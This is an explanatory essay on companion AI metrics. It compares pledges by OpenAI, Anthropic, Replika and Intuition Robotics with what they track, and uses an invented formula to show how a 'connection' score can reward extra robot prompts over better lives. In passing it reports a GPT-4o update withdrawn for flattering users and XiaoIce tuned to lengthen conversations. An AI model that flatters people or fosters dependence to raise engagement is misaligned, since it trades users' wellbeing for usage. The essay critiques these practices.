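# Whether "Depth of Connection" Metrics Bring Engagement Optimization Back into Companion AI

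## What do engagement, connection and wellbeing mean in companion AI?

Companion AI refers to chatbots, voice agents and robots that give people company or emotional support. The term covers products built for that purpose as well as general-purpose chatbots, which many people also talk to for company. A maker can judge such a product by how much people use it, how close they feel to it, or how their lives go once they have it, and a product may do well on one measure and badly on another.

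ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a stationary tabletop robot for older adults. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which the company's chief executive co-wrote, describes a lamp-like body with a touch screen and an upper part that swivels towards the user and lights up during conversation. ElliQ starts many of the conversations. Its software uses input from a camera and a microphone, along with the person's habits, mood and earlier choices, to suggest a chat, some music, a game or a video call. It makes these suggestions several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some users. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, the company puts average use at 50 interactions a day.

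Paro is a robot pet from the Japanese research institute AIST, a furry seal that responds when people stroke or hold it but cannot talk. Broadbent and colleagues consider softness an advantage of robot pets and the lack of conversation a limitation. ElliQ and Paro are both social robots, meaning physical devices that interact with people socially through speech, movement or touch.

Replika and Character.AI are apps built for relationships, which Axios describes as conversation, role-play and "emotional continuity", roughly the sense that the same character is there from one day to the next. Sara Megan Kay, a user who told Axios "We're lonely, not stupid," found Replika in 2021 after years of trying to get what she needed from the people in her life, and launched *My Husband, the Replika* in 2022.

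Some people also use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for companionship, though their makers did not design them for it and call such use rare. It may be more common in some places than in others. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Of these, 168 (39%) had talked to an AI in the previous three months for company, to share their day, to express feelings or to get reassurance. The questionnaire named Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, all general-purpose assistants. The sample was not random, so 39% is not a reliable estimate for the city.

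### Use, relationship and life

Engagement metrics count use, such as minutes, messages, interactions per day or active days. Retention is the share of users who still use a product, or return to it, after a given time. Use is the easiest thing to measure because a maker with access to the logs can get these counts with little extra work, though they need some adapting to the product (Paro has no messages).

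In *AI陪伴，聊天时间越长就越好吗？* ("AI companionship: is a longer chat a better one?"), 倔牛聊陪伴AI (2026), a Chinese commentator on companion products, defends usage counts up to a point. The commentator says a company should worry if many people download its app and nobody opens it the next day, but the counts don't show why people use it. Someone might chat for three hours because they are happily writing a story with a character, because they have had bad news and need to talk, because the AI keeps misunderstanding them and they have to repeat themselves, or because they meant to stop an hour ago but kept getting new questions.

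Connection is closer than engagement to what a companion is for. It includes whether the user trusts the product, feels close to it and tells it private things. A connection metric is any score meant to show how close, trusting or deep a user's relationship with the product is. "Depth of connection" is a label for all such scores, as there is no single standard metric.

A maker can ask users how they feel about the product or infer it from their behavior. Broadbent and colleagues write that users' "trust" in the robot ElliQ can be classified by the frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth of their interactions. Frequency is an engagement metric, and consistency is close to retention. A person who talks to the robot often, regularly and about many things would presumably be classified as trusting it.

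An outcome measure tracks change in the user's life, such as in loneliness, mood or contact with other people, rather than activity inside the product. Product logs record little of this, so someone has to ask users, ideally more than once. Any improvement might still have happened without the product or feature. To check, researchers can randomly assign some users to a holdout group that doesn't get it, then compare the two groups. Displacement, in which users shift time or confiding from people to the product, can also be detected only by looking at their lives outside the product.

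倔牛聊陪伴AI illustrates the difference with two imaginary elderly users. The first talks to the AI for more than an hour every day and is reluctant to stop. The second talks for little more than ten minutes. One day he mentions a friend he has not been in touch with for years, reminisces with the AI, and finds he wants to call the friend. Measured by minutes and messages, the first is the better user. The commentator does not judge whose life is better, since the first may enjoy every minute and the second's call may come to nothing. Still, a son or daughter would surely want to hear about the call, which a count of minutes would miss.

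Whether a connection score would pick this up depends on what the maker puts into the score. If it is based on how often and how long people talk, the user who talks for an hour a day will also be rated as more deeply connected. Any such score is a proxy, a measure used in place of the thing one cares about because it is easier to observe.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. People under pressure to raise a number find ways to do so, some of which don't improve what it was meant to measure.

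Some companies make an anti-engagement pledge, a public statement that they do not aim to maximize use or attention. A company could technically keep that pledge and replace minutes of use with connection as its target, while its designers still worked to make people talk more. The question here is whether this happens and how anyone outside the company could tell.

### Loneliness and isolation, attachment and dependence

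Loneliness is distress at a gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. Social isolation means having few ties or little contact with other people, whether or not the person minds. *Measuring loneliness* (2018), guidance for survey designers from Britain's Office for National Statistics, warns against confusing the two. In *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) compared the loneliness scores of 2,182 middle-aged and older Americans with circumstances such as whether they were married, whom they lived with and whether they volunteered. Each was associated with loneliness in the expected direction, but none explained more than 5% of the variation, meaning that many people are lonely despite being married, or not lonely despite having limited social lives.

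A companion chatbot might make a person feel less lonely without changing how many people they see. Whether that is a success depends partly on values, but a study would show an improvement if it measured only loneliness and no change if it measured only social contact.

Attachment and emotional dependence are also easy to confuse. Attachment is fondness for a product, familiarity with it and a wish to come back to it. Broadbent and colleagues report that many people who had ElliQ at home for six months or more considered it a friend, and that alone does not suggest harm. Emotional dependence is reliance on a product to manage feelings, with distress when it is unavailable or difficulty limiting use.

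Chen and colleagues measured dependence by averaging users' ratings of four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements concern relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when the usual application is unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and finding it hard to manage emotions without them. The researchers wrote the items for their own study and set no cut-off, so the index is exploratory and cannot support a diagnosis. It usefully leaves out both affection and hours of use. As the researchers point out, two people may talk to an AI equally often but rely on it to very different degrees.

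### The main questionnaires

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items. The current version, by the psychologist Daniel Russell, is in SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*. People rate from 1 to 4 how often they feel, for instance, left out, part of a group of friends, or that no one really knows them well. Researchers reverse the ratings for positive items, so that a higher score always means more loneliness. Some researchers then add up the ratings for a total between 20 and 80, as in *Investigating the relationships of different social media platform use with life satisfaction*. SPARQtools recommends averaging them instead, so a total of 46 in one paper is equivalent to an average of 2.3 in another.

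Twenty items are too many for a telephone interview, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three. They looked for the items most closely tied to the scale's main factor, dropped one for its awkward wording, and reduced the answer choices to "hardly ever", "some of the time" and "often". Respondents report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Scores run from 3 to 9. In a Chicago sample of 229 people, the short version correlated at 0.82 with the long one.

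ONS notes that no accepted score marks a person as lonely, and advises comparing averages over time or between groups. It also recommends asking directly "How often do you feel lonely?", although some people, perhaps especially older men, may not like to admit to loneliness. Many papers call the short version of the UCLA scale the "UCLA-3". ONS used a similar name until August 2025, when it added a correction saying that the short scale derives from the UCLA scale but does not officially carry its name.

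The De Jong Gierveld scale is another loneliness questionnaire, with 11 items and a score from 0 to 11. Six items cover emotional loneliness, such as a general sense of emptiness or missing a really close friend. Five cover social loneliness, such as whether there are plenty of people to lean on. *De Jong Gierveld Scale* (2021) classes scores of 0 to 2 as not lonely, 3 to 8 as moderately lonely, 9 or 10 as severely lonely, and 11 as very severely lonely. A middle answer counts towards loneliness on every item, so someone who answers "more or less" throughout is classed as very severely lonely. *De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019) sets out a six-item version that is scored the same way, from 0 to 6.

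Isolation needs a different instrument, usually the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6). It has the same three questions for relatives and for friends: how many you see or hear from at least once a month, how many you can talk to about private matters, and how many you could call on for help. Each answer is scored from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), so totals range from 0 to 30 (*Lubben Social Network Scale*). Higher scores are better, unlike on the loneliness scales. Chen and colleagues treated a score below 12 as a limited network. They also excluded AI systems from the count, which was sensible because some people in this population call a robot their friend. The three-item loneliness scale has no such exclusion, so a person might well answer its companionship question with the robot in mind.

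The World Health Organization's WHO-5 Well-Being Index (WHO, 2024) covers mood and energy. People rate five statements about the last two weeks: that they felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woke up rested, and had days full of things that interested them. Each statement gets 0 to 5 points, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. A score below 50 is a suggested sign of poor wellbeing and a reason to look further. None of the statements mentions other people, so someone who sees nobody can still score well.

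### Why older users are the test case

People lose ties as they age because they outlive spouses and friends, they move, and their children leave. In the Guangzhou survey by Chen and colleagues, 18% of respondents had been bereaved in the past year, 17% had some limitation in everyday activities, and 16% lived alone. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) estimates that up to one in three older adults are socially isolated.

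These people are also the best commercial fit for companion robots. Broadbent and colleagues write that ElliQ was most suitable for older adults who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. Heavy use by such a person is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the robot is good company or that the person has no other company.

Cognitive decline makes measurement even harder. WHO says loneliness and isolation make cognitive decline more likely, so some users will already have it and others will develop it while they own the device. A loneliness questionnaire only works if people can report their own feelings, and ONS advises against letting anyone else answer for them. In the American survey that Hughes and colleagues used, 344 of the 3,008 people selected for the loneliness questions were too ill or incapacitated to be interviewed themselves. They therefore have no loneliness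 score, though a device in their home would still log interactions.

The older person is often not the customer. The programmes that Broadbent and colleagues describe placed ElliQ through agencies for the ageing, family clinics, visiting nurses and Meals on Wheels, and the users paid nothing. Intuition Robotics (2026) has since announced reimbursement across Washington State. The company behind a chatbot app notices when a dissatisfied user cancels a subscription, but someone whose robot comes from a public agency can only stop using it. The agency doesn't use the robot itself, so it has to rely on what the maker reports. To keep busy physicians informed, Broadbent and colleagues present a one-page weekly summary of the person's activity, captioned "patient usage report".

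## What have companion makers promised, and what do they measure?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika have all publicly distanced themselves from engagement, but they have promised different things. A company can promise to ignore an internal metric, leave certain tricks out of its product, train its model towards certain behavior, or make its money in a certain way. Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Any user can see whether an app shows advertisements, but only employees know which metrics its managers follow.

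### What the pledges cover

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced tests of ads on the free and $8-a-month plans, makes the narrower promise that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It also promises to put user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The promise about time spent was timely because advertising gives a company a new reason to want people's time.

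It is easier to check whether a company has kept a pledge about design. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that appear during long sessions. Users see a message that they have been chatting a while and are asked whether this is a good time for a break. They can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". Anyone can trigger the reminder by chatting for long enough, but only OpenAI knows how many people press each button. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Fortune (2023) that Replika tries to nudge users off the platform and towards real people.

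Anthropic's pledge is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have and which it uses to train them. Claude should not flatter people or try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Some reliance is fine, such as that of a person who asks for code and, on reflection, would not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Claude may be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

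This standard is more demanding than a promise about minutes of use, but it is also vaguer because somebody has to judge what is in the person's interest. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution. Anthropic has committed to reporting such gaps in the system cards it publishes with new models. The constitution covers the general-access models but not all of the specialized ones.

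The fourth kind of pledge concerns the business model. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises to keep ads out of conversations with Claude, which it funds through business contracts and subscriptions. It leaves open the possibility of revisiting that decision, but says it would be open about why. Kuyda similarly told Fortune that because Replika relies on subscriptions, it did not try to maximize engagement. By August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), she wanted a ban on advertising as a business model for AI companions. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to maximize use but don't remove it, because a person who stops opening an app will probably stop paying for it eventually.

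Other statements are too broad to classify. Rita Popova of Replika said in Axios' *Replika exec* (2023), "We need to be vigilant about not optimizing for engagement." In a talk quoted in Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, Kuyda urged developers not to optimize for engagement or any other metric that is bad for people, and complained that companion companies win praise for high engagement numbers. Her stated goal for Replika is human flourishing, which according to TBPN Digest she defines as close relationships, life satisfaction, purpose and mental health, rather than retention or time in the app.

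ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, has made promises too. Its chief executive, Dor Skuler, told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) in *Negotiating independence* that ElliQ never claims to be human. A doctor or relative may recommend a health goal, but the robot adopts it only if the older person agrees. Neither promise is about limiting engagement, and the company presents high engagement as an achievement. Broadbent and colleagues, including Skuler, call the robot "highly engaging for older people" in their abstract.

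### The pledges beside the numbers

Companies rarely publish their dashboards, so most of the numbers come from interviews and advertising. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, discussed its numbers in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). Kuyda discussed Replika's in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO* (about early 2024).

| Company | Promise | What it covers | What the company tracks or advertises | Source for the last column |
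|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does not judge success by time spent or clicks | Dashboard figure | Whether users return daily, weekly or monthly | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Does not optimize for time spent; puts trust ahead of revenue | Dashboard figure, business priorities | Weekly active users, long-term retention | BG2Pod |
| Anthropic | Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance | Training objective | No product metric named | Askell and colleagues |
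| Anthropic | No ads in Claude | Business model | No product metric named | Anthropic |
| Replika | Does not maximize engagement, because it sells subscriptions; nudges users towards people | Business model, design practice | Whether users report being happier or less lonely | Fortune |
| Replika | Aims at human flourishing, not retention or time in app | General aim | Share of conversations that make people feel better | The Cognitive Revolution |
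| Intuition Robotics | ElliQ never claims to be human; users must agree to goals | Design practice (no anti-engagement pledge) | Contacts per day, first-month retention, health goals met, "trust" | Oitzman and Demaitre |

A company may advertise a number without optimizing for it. Intuition Robotics, for example, may quote its daily interactions because they impress journalists and public agencies, while its engineers work on something else. The evidence would be stronger if a company used the number to choose between versions of its product, set its staff a goal for it, or trained a model to raise it. Most of these companies have disclosed little or nothing of the kind, so what they optimize for is largely a guess. Outsiders know more about OpenAI, mainly because its employees have talked to reporters.

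### Return visits at OpenAI

In the same post in which it plays down time spent and clicks, OpenAI writes that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This reasoning has some merit, since someone who gets a useless explanation of their lab results will probably ask elsewhere next time.

Anthropic counts return visits as a measure of engagement, whereas OpenAI offers them as an alternative to engagement metrics. In its post on advertising, Anthropic describes engagement as the amount of time people spend using Claude and how often they return, and warns that neither is necessarily aligned with being helpful.

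Anthropic seems to be right, at least about companionship. OpenAI's examples of good use include preparing for a tough conversation with a boss and understanding lab results. A person can finish these tasks and leave. Someone who comes for company has no task to finish and gets what they came for by staying, so their return the next evening is equally consistent with a good companion and a bad habit.

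OpenAI was tracking return visits well before the pledge. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Turley told them that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial at the time, and some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure, and OpenAI used it to help choose which GPT-4o update to release. The company reversed that choice within days because the update flattered people.

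In October 2025, two months after the pledge, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. The goals in an accompanying memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In the same announcement, according to employees who could see it, he wrote that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, which suggests that he saw connection and daily use as related.

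The goal is compatible with the wording of the August pledge. Someone who asks one question adds as much to the count of daily active users as someone who talks for five hours. OpenAI could also have reached the goal by attracting new people, without getting anyone to come back more often. Still, the head of the product had set his staff an engagement target. OpenAI calls what it wants "healthy engagement".

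In March 2026, an interviewer on BG2Pod asked Turley for the one thing he optimizes. He first answered that there isn't one. People come to ChatGPT to get healthy, start a company or do their taxes, he said, and the true measure is whether it helps them do that. The interviewer then gave him 100 points to distribute among metrics, and he put all of them on long-term retention. He argued that if enough people are back in three months, the product must be solving their problems, and revenue follows from that.

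These answers are consistent, because OpenAI cannot easily observe whether hundreds of millions of people have reached their goals, and Turley uses retention as a proxy. He credited search and personalization with raising retention. ChatGPT used to be a product for work, with dips in use at weekends and in the summer, and these features gave people reasons to return to it in their private lives. In his account, personalization helps because ChatGPT and the user get to know each other over time. That is a respectable way for a tool to become more useful, but it is also roughly how one would describe a friendship, and Turley presents it as a cause of retention.

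OpenAI's finance chief values persistence for commercial reasons. Two days after the company's pledge about time spent, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reported record numbers of weekly and daily users. Friar wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the business. The passage is about software that manages projects and carries out tasks, not about companionship, but OpenAI has no obvious commercial reason to value a habit of nightly conversation less.

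OpenAI also measures trust, the other half of the January pledge. In a March 2026 update to *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT"), the company reported that its ads had no impact on "consumer trust metrics". It did not define the metrics or give a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether they come from surveys in which people rate how far they trust the answers, or from behavior, such as whether people who have seen ads keep using the product. The two would support quite different conclusions.

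For a long time the total number of users was itself a target. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, reports that OpenAI announced a billion users at the end of July 2026, after missing an internal goal of reaching that number by the end of 2025. That December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that user numbers would no longer be the most important metric. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, names the replacement as "time-discounted revenue", which is expected future revenue converted into today's value. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the memo, adds that Brockman called weekly active users a proxy that needs a further step before it turns into revenue. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly active users by then, 100 million of whom paid.

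The August 2025 post used return visits as a proxy for usefulness, whereas Brockman's memo uses weekly use as a proxy for revenue. It isn't clear how this will affect people who use ChatGPT as a companion. A free user who talks all night uses computing power the company could sell to someone else, so a revenue target may well reduce the incentive to prolong such conversations. But advertising and subscriptions both tend to earn more from people who keep coming back, and a person familiar with the company's plans said it still intends to increase weekly users. The memo is also hard to reconcile with the promise, less than a year old, to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue, although Brockman did write that OpenAI should resist pressures that get in the way of its mission.

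### Anthropic's missing numbers

Anthropic offers much less to compare, because neither its constitution nor its post on advertising names a measure by which it judges Claude as a product. The company analyzes conversations, keeping the data private and anonymous, and reports that an appreciable portion are sensitive or deeply personal. It could presumably calculate how often the people in those conversations return. It is unknown whether it does so or whether anyone at the company has a goal for it, and the lack of a published metric is weak evidence either way.

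Outsiders can test a pledge about training without the company's help, which they can't do with a pledge about the metrics a company tracks. A researcher can pose as a lonely user, say goodnight, and see whether Claude lets the conversation end. This would show whether Claude's behavior matches the document, though not what Anthropic measures.

### Replika's "feeling better" metric

Kuyda is unusually specific about what Replika measures. She told The Cognitive Revolution that its main metric is the share of conversations that make people feel better, and that this share had grown "pretty dramatically" over the previous year. The company also gives questionnaires to selected users and tracks the results over time. She did not say what the share was, how the questions were worded or how Replika selects the users.

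The share of conversations that leave users feeling better is a much better metric for a companion than minutes, because it doesn't automatically rise when people talk more. A user who feels better after nine of ten conversations in a month scores 90%, and so does one who feels better after 270 of 300. A designer couldn't raise the score merely by sending more notifications, and would have to improve the conversations, or at least how people feel after them.

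But the metric is very different from flourishing as Kuyda defines it. It records how someone feels after a conversation, while close relationships, life satisfaction, purpose and mental health have to be judged over months and years. Someone could feel better after every chat for a year and still have no more friends than before. The metric also excludes users who have left, whether because the app was taking over their life or because they met someone.

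The questions Kuyda described to Fortune in 2023, about whether users are happier or less lonely after interacting with Replika, come closer to measuring outcomes. So does a survey of about 1,000 users that Stanford researchers ran in late 2021, which covered, among other things, whether people had become more or less social. Kuyda stressed to The Cognitive Revolution that her company had helped only with the practical side of the survey. More recently, in MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, she said that Replika was measuring the effects of its product and working with researchers. None of this shows how much such results influence what Replika decides to build. The company also has not given figures for how often the app encourages users to spend time with other people, or how often they do so.

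Replika seems to have a connection metric too. In the TBPN Digest summary, Kuyda says its data show that people became more attached to a model that was sometimes unsure than to one that always had an answer. Replika must have compared attachment across models, perhaps through questionnaires, logs or customer complaints. How it uses the comparison isn't public. Kuyda also says that a company can't run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, on people who are already attached. Replika still runs a small model from 2020 for users who refuse to move to a newer one, which respects their preference and also keeps them as customers.

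The Cognitive Revolution's outline of the interview describes the relationship people have with their Replika as a "moat", an advantage that protects a company from competitors. If people stay because they are attached, attachment predicts retention, so even a company that pledges to ignore retention has a financial reason to deepen the bond.

The numbers used in publicity are more conventional. Kuyda's biography in Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* credits her with over 30 million users since 2017 and one of the largest datasets of conversations that make people feel better. The user figure seems to be cumulative, so it would include people who tried the app once. According to Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025), Nomi and Character.AI also report millions of users, some of whom describe deep emotional attachments.

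### How ElliQ's maker defines trust

Use and connection are most closely linked in ElliQ. Broadbent and colleagues describe the algorithm that decides when the robot should speak up, then immediately present "trust" (their quotation marks) as a result of it. They list four signs of this trust: frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth.

They give no formula, weights or cut-offs. Frequency presumably means how often the person interacts with ElliQ, variety how many different things they do with it, and consistency how regularly they use it. Conversational depth could mean the number of exchanges on one topic or how personal the topic is. All four describe what the person does with ElliQ and can be measured without asking whether the person trusts it.

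*She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) describes a visit to Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old widow in New York State who had had an ElliQ for four months. The robot keeps her company throughout the day, and she says she loves it, but she tells it nothing too personal because she doesn't quite trust a listening device with that information. She would presumably score well on frequency and consistency. Only conversational depth could reveal her reservations, and only if it measures what people confide rather than how long they talk.

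The paper states that trust *can* be classified this way. It doesn't state that Intuition Robotics does so regularly or rewards anyone for the result, so it isn't evidence that the company runs its business on this score. In January 2026, Oitzman and Demaitre reported the company saying that trust is "a central metric" in its system, in a passage about how the robot negotiates goals with its users. They don't define the metric, which may be the 2024 classification, a later version of it, or only a figure of speech.

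### Fifty interactions a day

The company and its partners have disclosed much more about the number of interactions. In September 2023 the director of New York's Office for the Aging, Greg Olsen, told Fry that participants in the state's programme averaged 33.6 separate interactions with ElliQ a day. Broadbent and colleagues reported that users in the New York pilot interacted with it about 30 times a day, on multiple days a week. In January 2026 Skuler told Oitzman and Demaitre that good health care providers take pride in contacting patients once a month, and "We do it 45 times a day." The latest figure, which the company gave Axios in May 2026, is 50 a day, or about one interaction every 19 minutes over a 16-hour waking day.

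The figure rose by almost half, from 33.6 to 50, in under three years, but this may not be a real trend. The first figure describes one state's programme, which gave the robot to socially isolated people, while the later ones seem to describe users in general. Nobody has published a definition of an interaction, so a half-hour trivia game might count once or 40 times, and a reminder to drink water might count even if the person ignores it. The total may also include the times Elicati has to repeat herself before ElliQ understands, and the times it interrupts her conversations with other people because somebody said its name.

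The average also depends on which days are counted. The 173 survey respondents in the 2024 paper used the robot on anywhere from 17.9% to 100% of the days since they registered. Someone who used it 30 times on one day in five, and not at all on the others, would average six uses a day over the whole period.

Skuler told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, that the AI initiates around 60% of these interactions. If that share still held in May 2026, ElliQ would start about 30 of the 50 daily interactions and the user about 20. Twenty a day is a lot, and suggests that many people like talking to it. But the total of 50 depends on both how much people want to talk to the robot and how often its maker has it speak.

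According to Wessling, the robot's algorithms combine many signals into a confidence score, which estimates whether this is the right time to engage the user. Depending on the score, ElliQ may turn to the user and start talking, or do something less intrusive, such as switching on a light or flashing a message on its screen. It can also bring up something specific from earlier conversations to motivate the user. The interruptions are meant to support goals the user has set, such as exercising more, learning new things or managing a health problem.

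Intuition Robotics tested its robot with about 200 people in 2018 and 2019, collecting usage patterns, interviews and, in some homes, video. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the results allowed the company to calibrate the frequency and nature of the robot's proactive behavior, among other things. They don't say what the company was calibrating for. It might have wanted more interaction, fewer annoyed users, more completed activities or some mixture, and these would call for different settings.

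A high count may also reflect good care. Olsen's typical client is an 83-year-old woman on a low income with between four and ten chronic conditions. Someone like that can easily benefit from several reminders a day about medication, water and meals, and Broadbent and colleagues report that most interactions in the New York pilot related to wellbeing. Marie Defrancesco, an 82-year-old who is homebound because of leg problems, told Fry that ElliQ greets her in the morning, plays trivia with her and leads her through breathing exercises at bedtime. It would be odd to criticize ElliQ for raising the count this way, but the count would be the same if half the prompts were pointless.

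### Goals met, and the outside world

Intuition Robotics also advertises results other than how much people use ElliQ. As a wellness coach, ElliQ has kept over 90% of users through the first month, and 60% of users meet or exceed their health goals, according to Oitzman and Demaitre.

The retention figure means little because the novelty may not have worn off after only a month, and the robot stays in the person's home whether or not they still want the coaching. It is also unclear what someone would have to do to be counted as a lost user.

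The figure for goals is more interesting because it concerns something the person wanted to achieve, but its value depends on details the company hasn't given. The company hasn't said whether the 60% is a share of everyone who started or only of those who stayed. It also hasn't said whether users reported their own success or a sensor recorded it. Goals vary in difficulty, and a robot that needs the user's consent to a goal may end up with easy ones. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these people would have walked more or slept better anyway.

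The company's recent survey also found that 85% of users feel more connected to the outside world. This is weak evidence against displacement because the phrase is so broad. A virtual trip to the Seychelles, which ElliQ offers, could make a person feel more connected to the outside world without putting them in contact with anyone. On a more specific item in the 2024 paper, 56% agreed or strongly agreed that the robot helped them connect to other people. The higher figure in the later survey doesn't show that the robot got better at this, because the samples differed and the broader wording probably accounts for some of the gap.

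In the earlier survey, ElliQ itself presented the questions, after at least 30 days in the home. Of the 278 people approached, 173 answered. They had used the robot on more days than those who did not, so heavier users were overrepresented. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and recommend following up with the people who did not answer.

ElliQ's newer functions could produce better data. It can now use ordinary conversation, for instance about a trip to the market, to score how well a person manages everyday activities, and doctors or long-term care providers can follow the score over time. It uses its camera to assess balance and the risk of falling. It also watches for changes in sleep, mood and daily activity, and can alert clinicians or relatives. These are measures of the user's life, but the robot obtains several of them by getting the user to talk, so it will have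 less data on people who talk to it less. Oitzman and Demaitre describe the functions, but the company gave them no figures on whether people with an ElliQ stay independent for longer or fall less often.

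## How can a connection score become an engagement score?

A connection score can lead a company to build whatever makes people talk more, even if nobody intends it. The company may calculate the score from usage logs, or it may ask users how close they feel and find that those who feel closest also use the product most. The average may leave out people who quit. Engineers may train a model on the score, and the model may learn to raise it in ways they didn't want. Several of these problems can affect the same score at once.

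### Scores built from usage logs

If a connection score includes frequency of use, more use counts as more connection by definition. ElliQ's signs of trust include frequency, but Microsoft's XiaoIce, a chatbot launched in China in 2014, is a clearer example. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe XiaoIce as a companion with which people form long-term emotional connections. They measured its success by conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting, and optimized the chatbot to raise that number, which reached 23. The metric doesn't measure emotion, so 23 turns spent arguing with XiaoIce count as much as 23 turns spent confiding in it.

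Zhou and colleagues averaged the metric over one to six months, which they thought would rule out many ways of gaming it. A bot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can lengthen today's conversation, but few people will come back to it. A bot that quickly books a concert ticket shortens today's conversation but earns trust. Averaging works well against tricks that annoy people, but less well against tricks they enjoy at the time. A user who needs XiaoIce less after six months also still lowers the average.

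An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that the maker of a companion robot scores connection as

C = 0.4·frequency + 0.2·variety + 0.2·consistency + 0.2·depth

with each part in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely users differ. The company tests two changes. In the first, the robot starts more conversations, which raises frequency by 1 and consistency by 0.5. In the second, the robot helps people join a local club. They are out more, so frequency falls by 0.5, but they have more to talk about when they get home, so variety rises by 0.2 and depth by 0.1.

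The extra prompts raise C by 0.5 and the club lowers it by 0.14. A company that judges the test on C will ship the prompts. The formula for C doesn't include loneliness, so this would happen even if the club had made people much less lonely and the prompts hadn't helped them at all.

The obvious response is to change the weights.

| Weights (frequency, variety, consistency, depth) | More prompts | Club | Higher score |
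|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.50 | −0.14 | Prompts |
| 0.25 each | +0.38 | −0.05 | Prompts |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.04 | Prompts |
| 0, then a third each | +0.17 | +0.10 | Prompts |
| 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | +0.15 | Club |

The club outscores the prompts only when frequency and consistency both have little or no weight. Removing frequency alone isn't enough, because consistency also rises when the robot speaks up more often. If frequency has more than about 12% of the weight, the prompts score higher however the company divides the rest.

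Even in the last row, the club wins only because it gives people things to tell the robot. But someone who makes friends at the club may well talk to the robot less often, less regularly, about fewer things and less personally. All four parts of the score would then fall, so the total would fall under any set of positive weights. A negative weight on frequency would favor the club, but it would also favor a robot that people avoid because it is tiresome.

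The company could add loneliness to the score. Suppose the club reduces loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations and the prompts don't change it. If loneliness gets 20% of the weight and C gets 80%, the prompts still score higher, at 0.40 to the club's −0.05. The club scores higher only if loneliness gets more than 68% of the weight. A company could therefore truthfully say that its score includes wellbeing while usage still decided every test.

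The prompts aren't necessarily a bad idea, since a forgetful person living alone might welcome them. But C would favor them whether or not anyone welcomed them.

### When close users are heavy users

A maker can ask people how close they feel instead of relying on usage logs. The evidence so far suggests that their answers often track how much they use the product.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, along with the users' questionnaire scores. Three of the scales measured how far the chatbot seemed to have a mind of its own, how strong a one-sided social bond the user felt with it, and how engaged the user was. A single factor accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in these scales, so the researchers merged them into one measure of "companion bond". This suggests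 that a company would rank its users in much the same order whether it surveyed them about their bond or their engagement. It doesn't show that bond scores and usage logs are interchangeable, because the engagement scale was not a count of messages.

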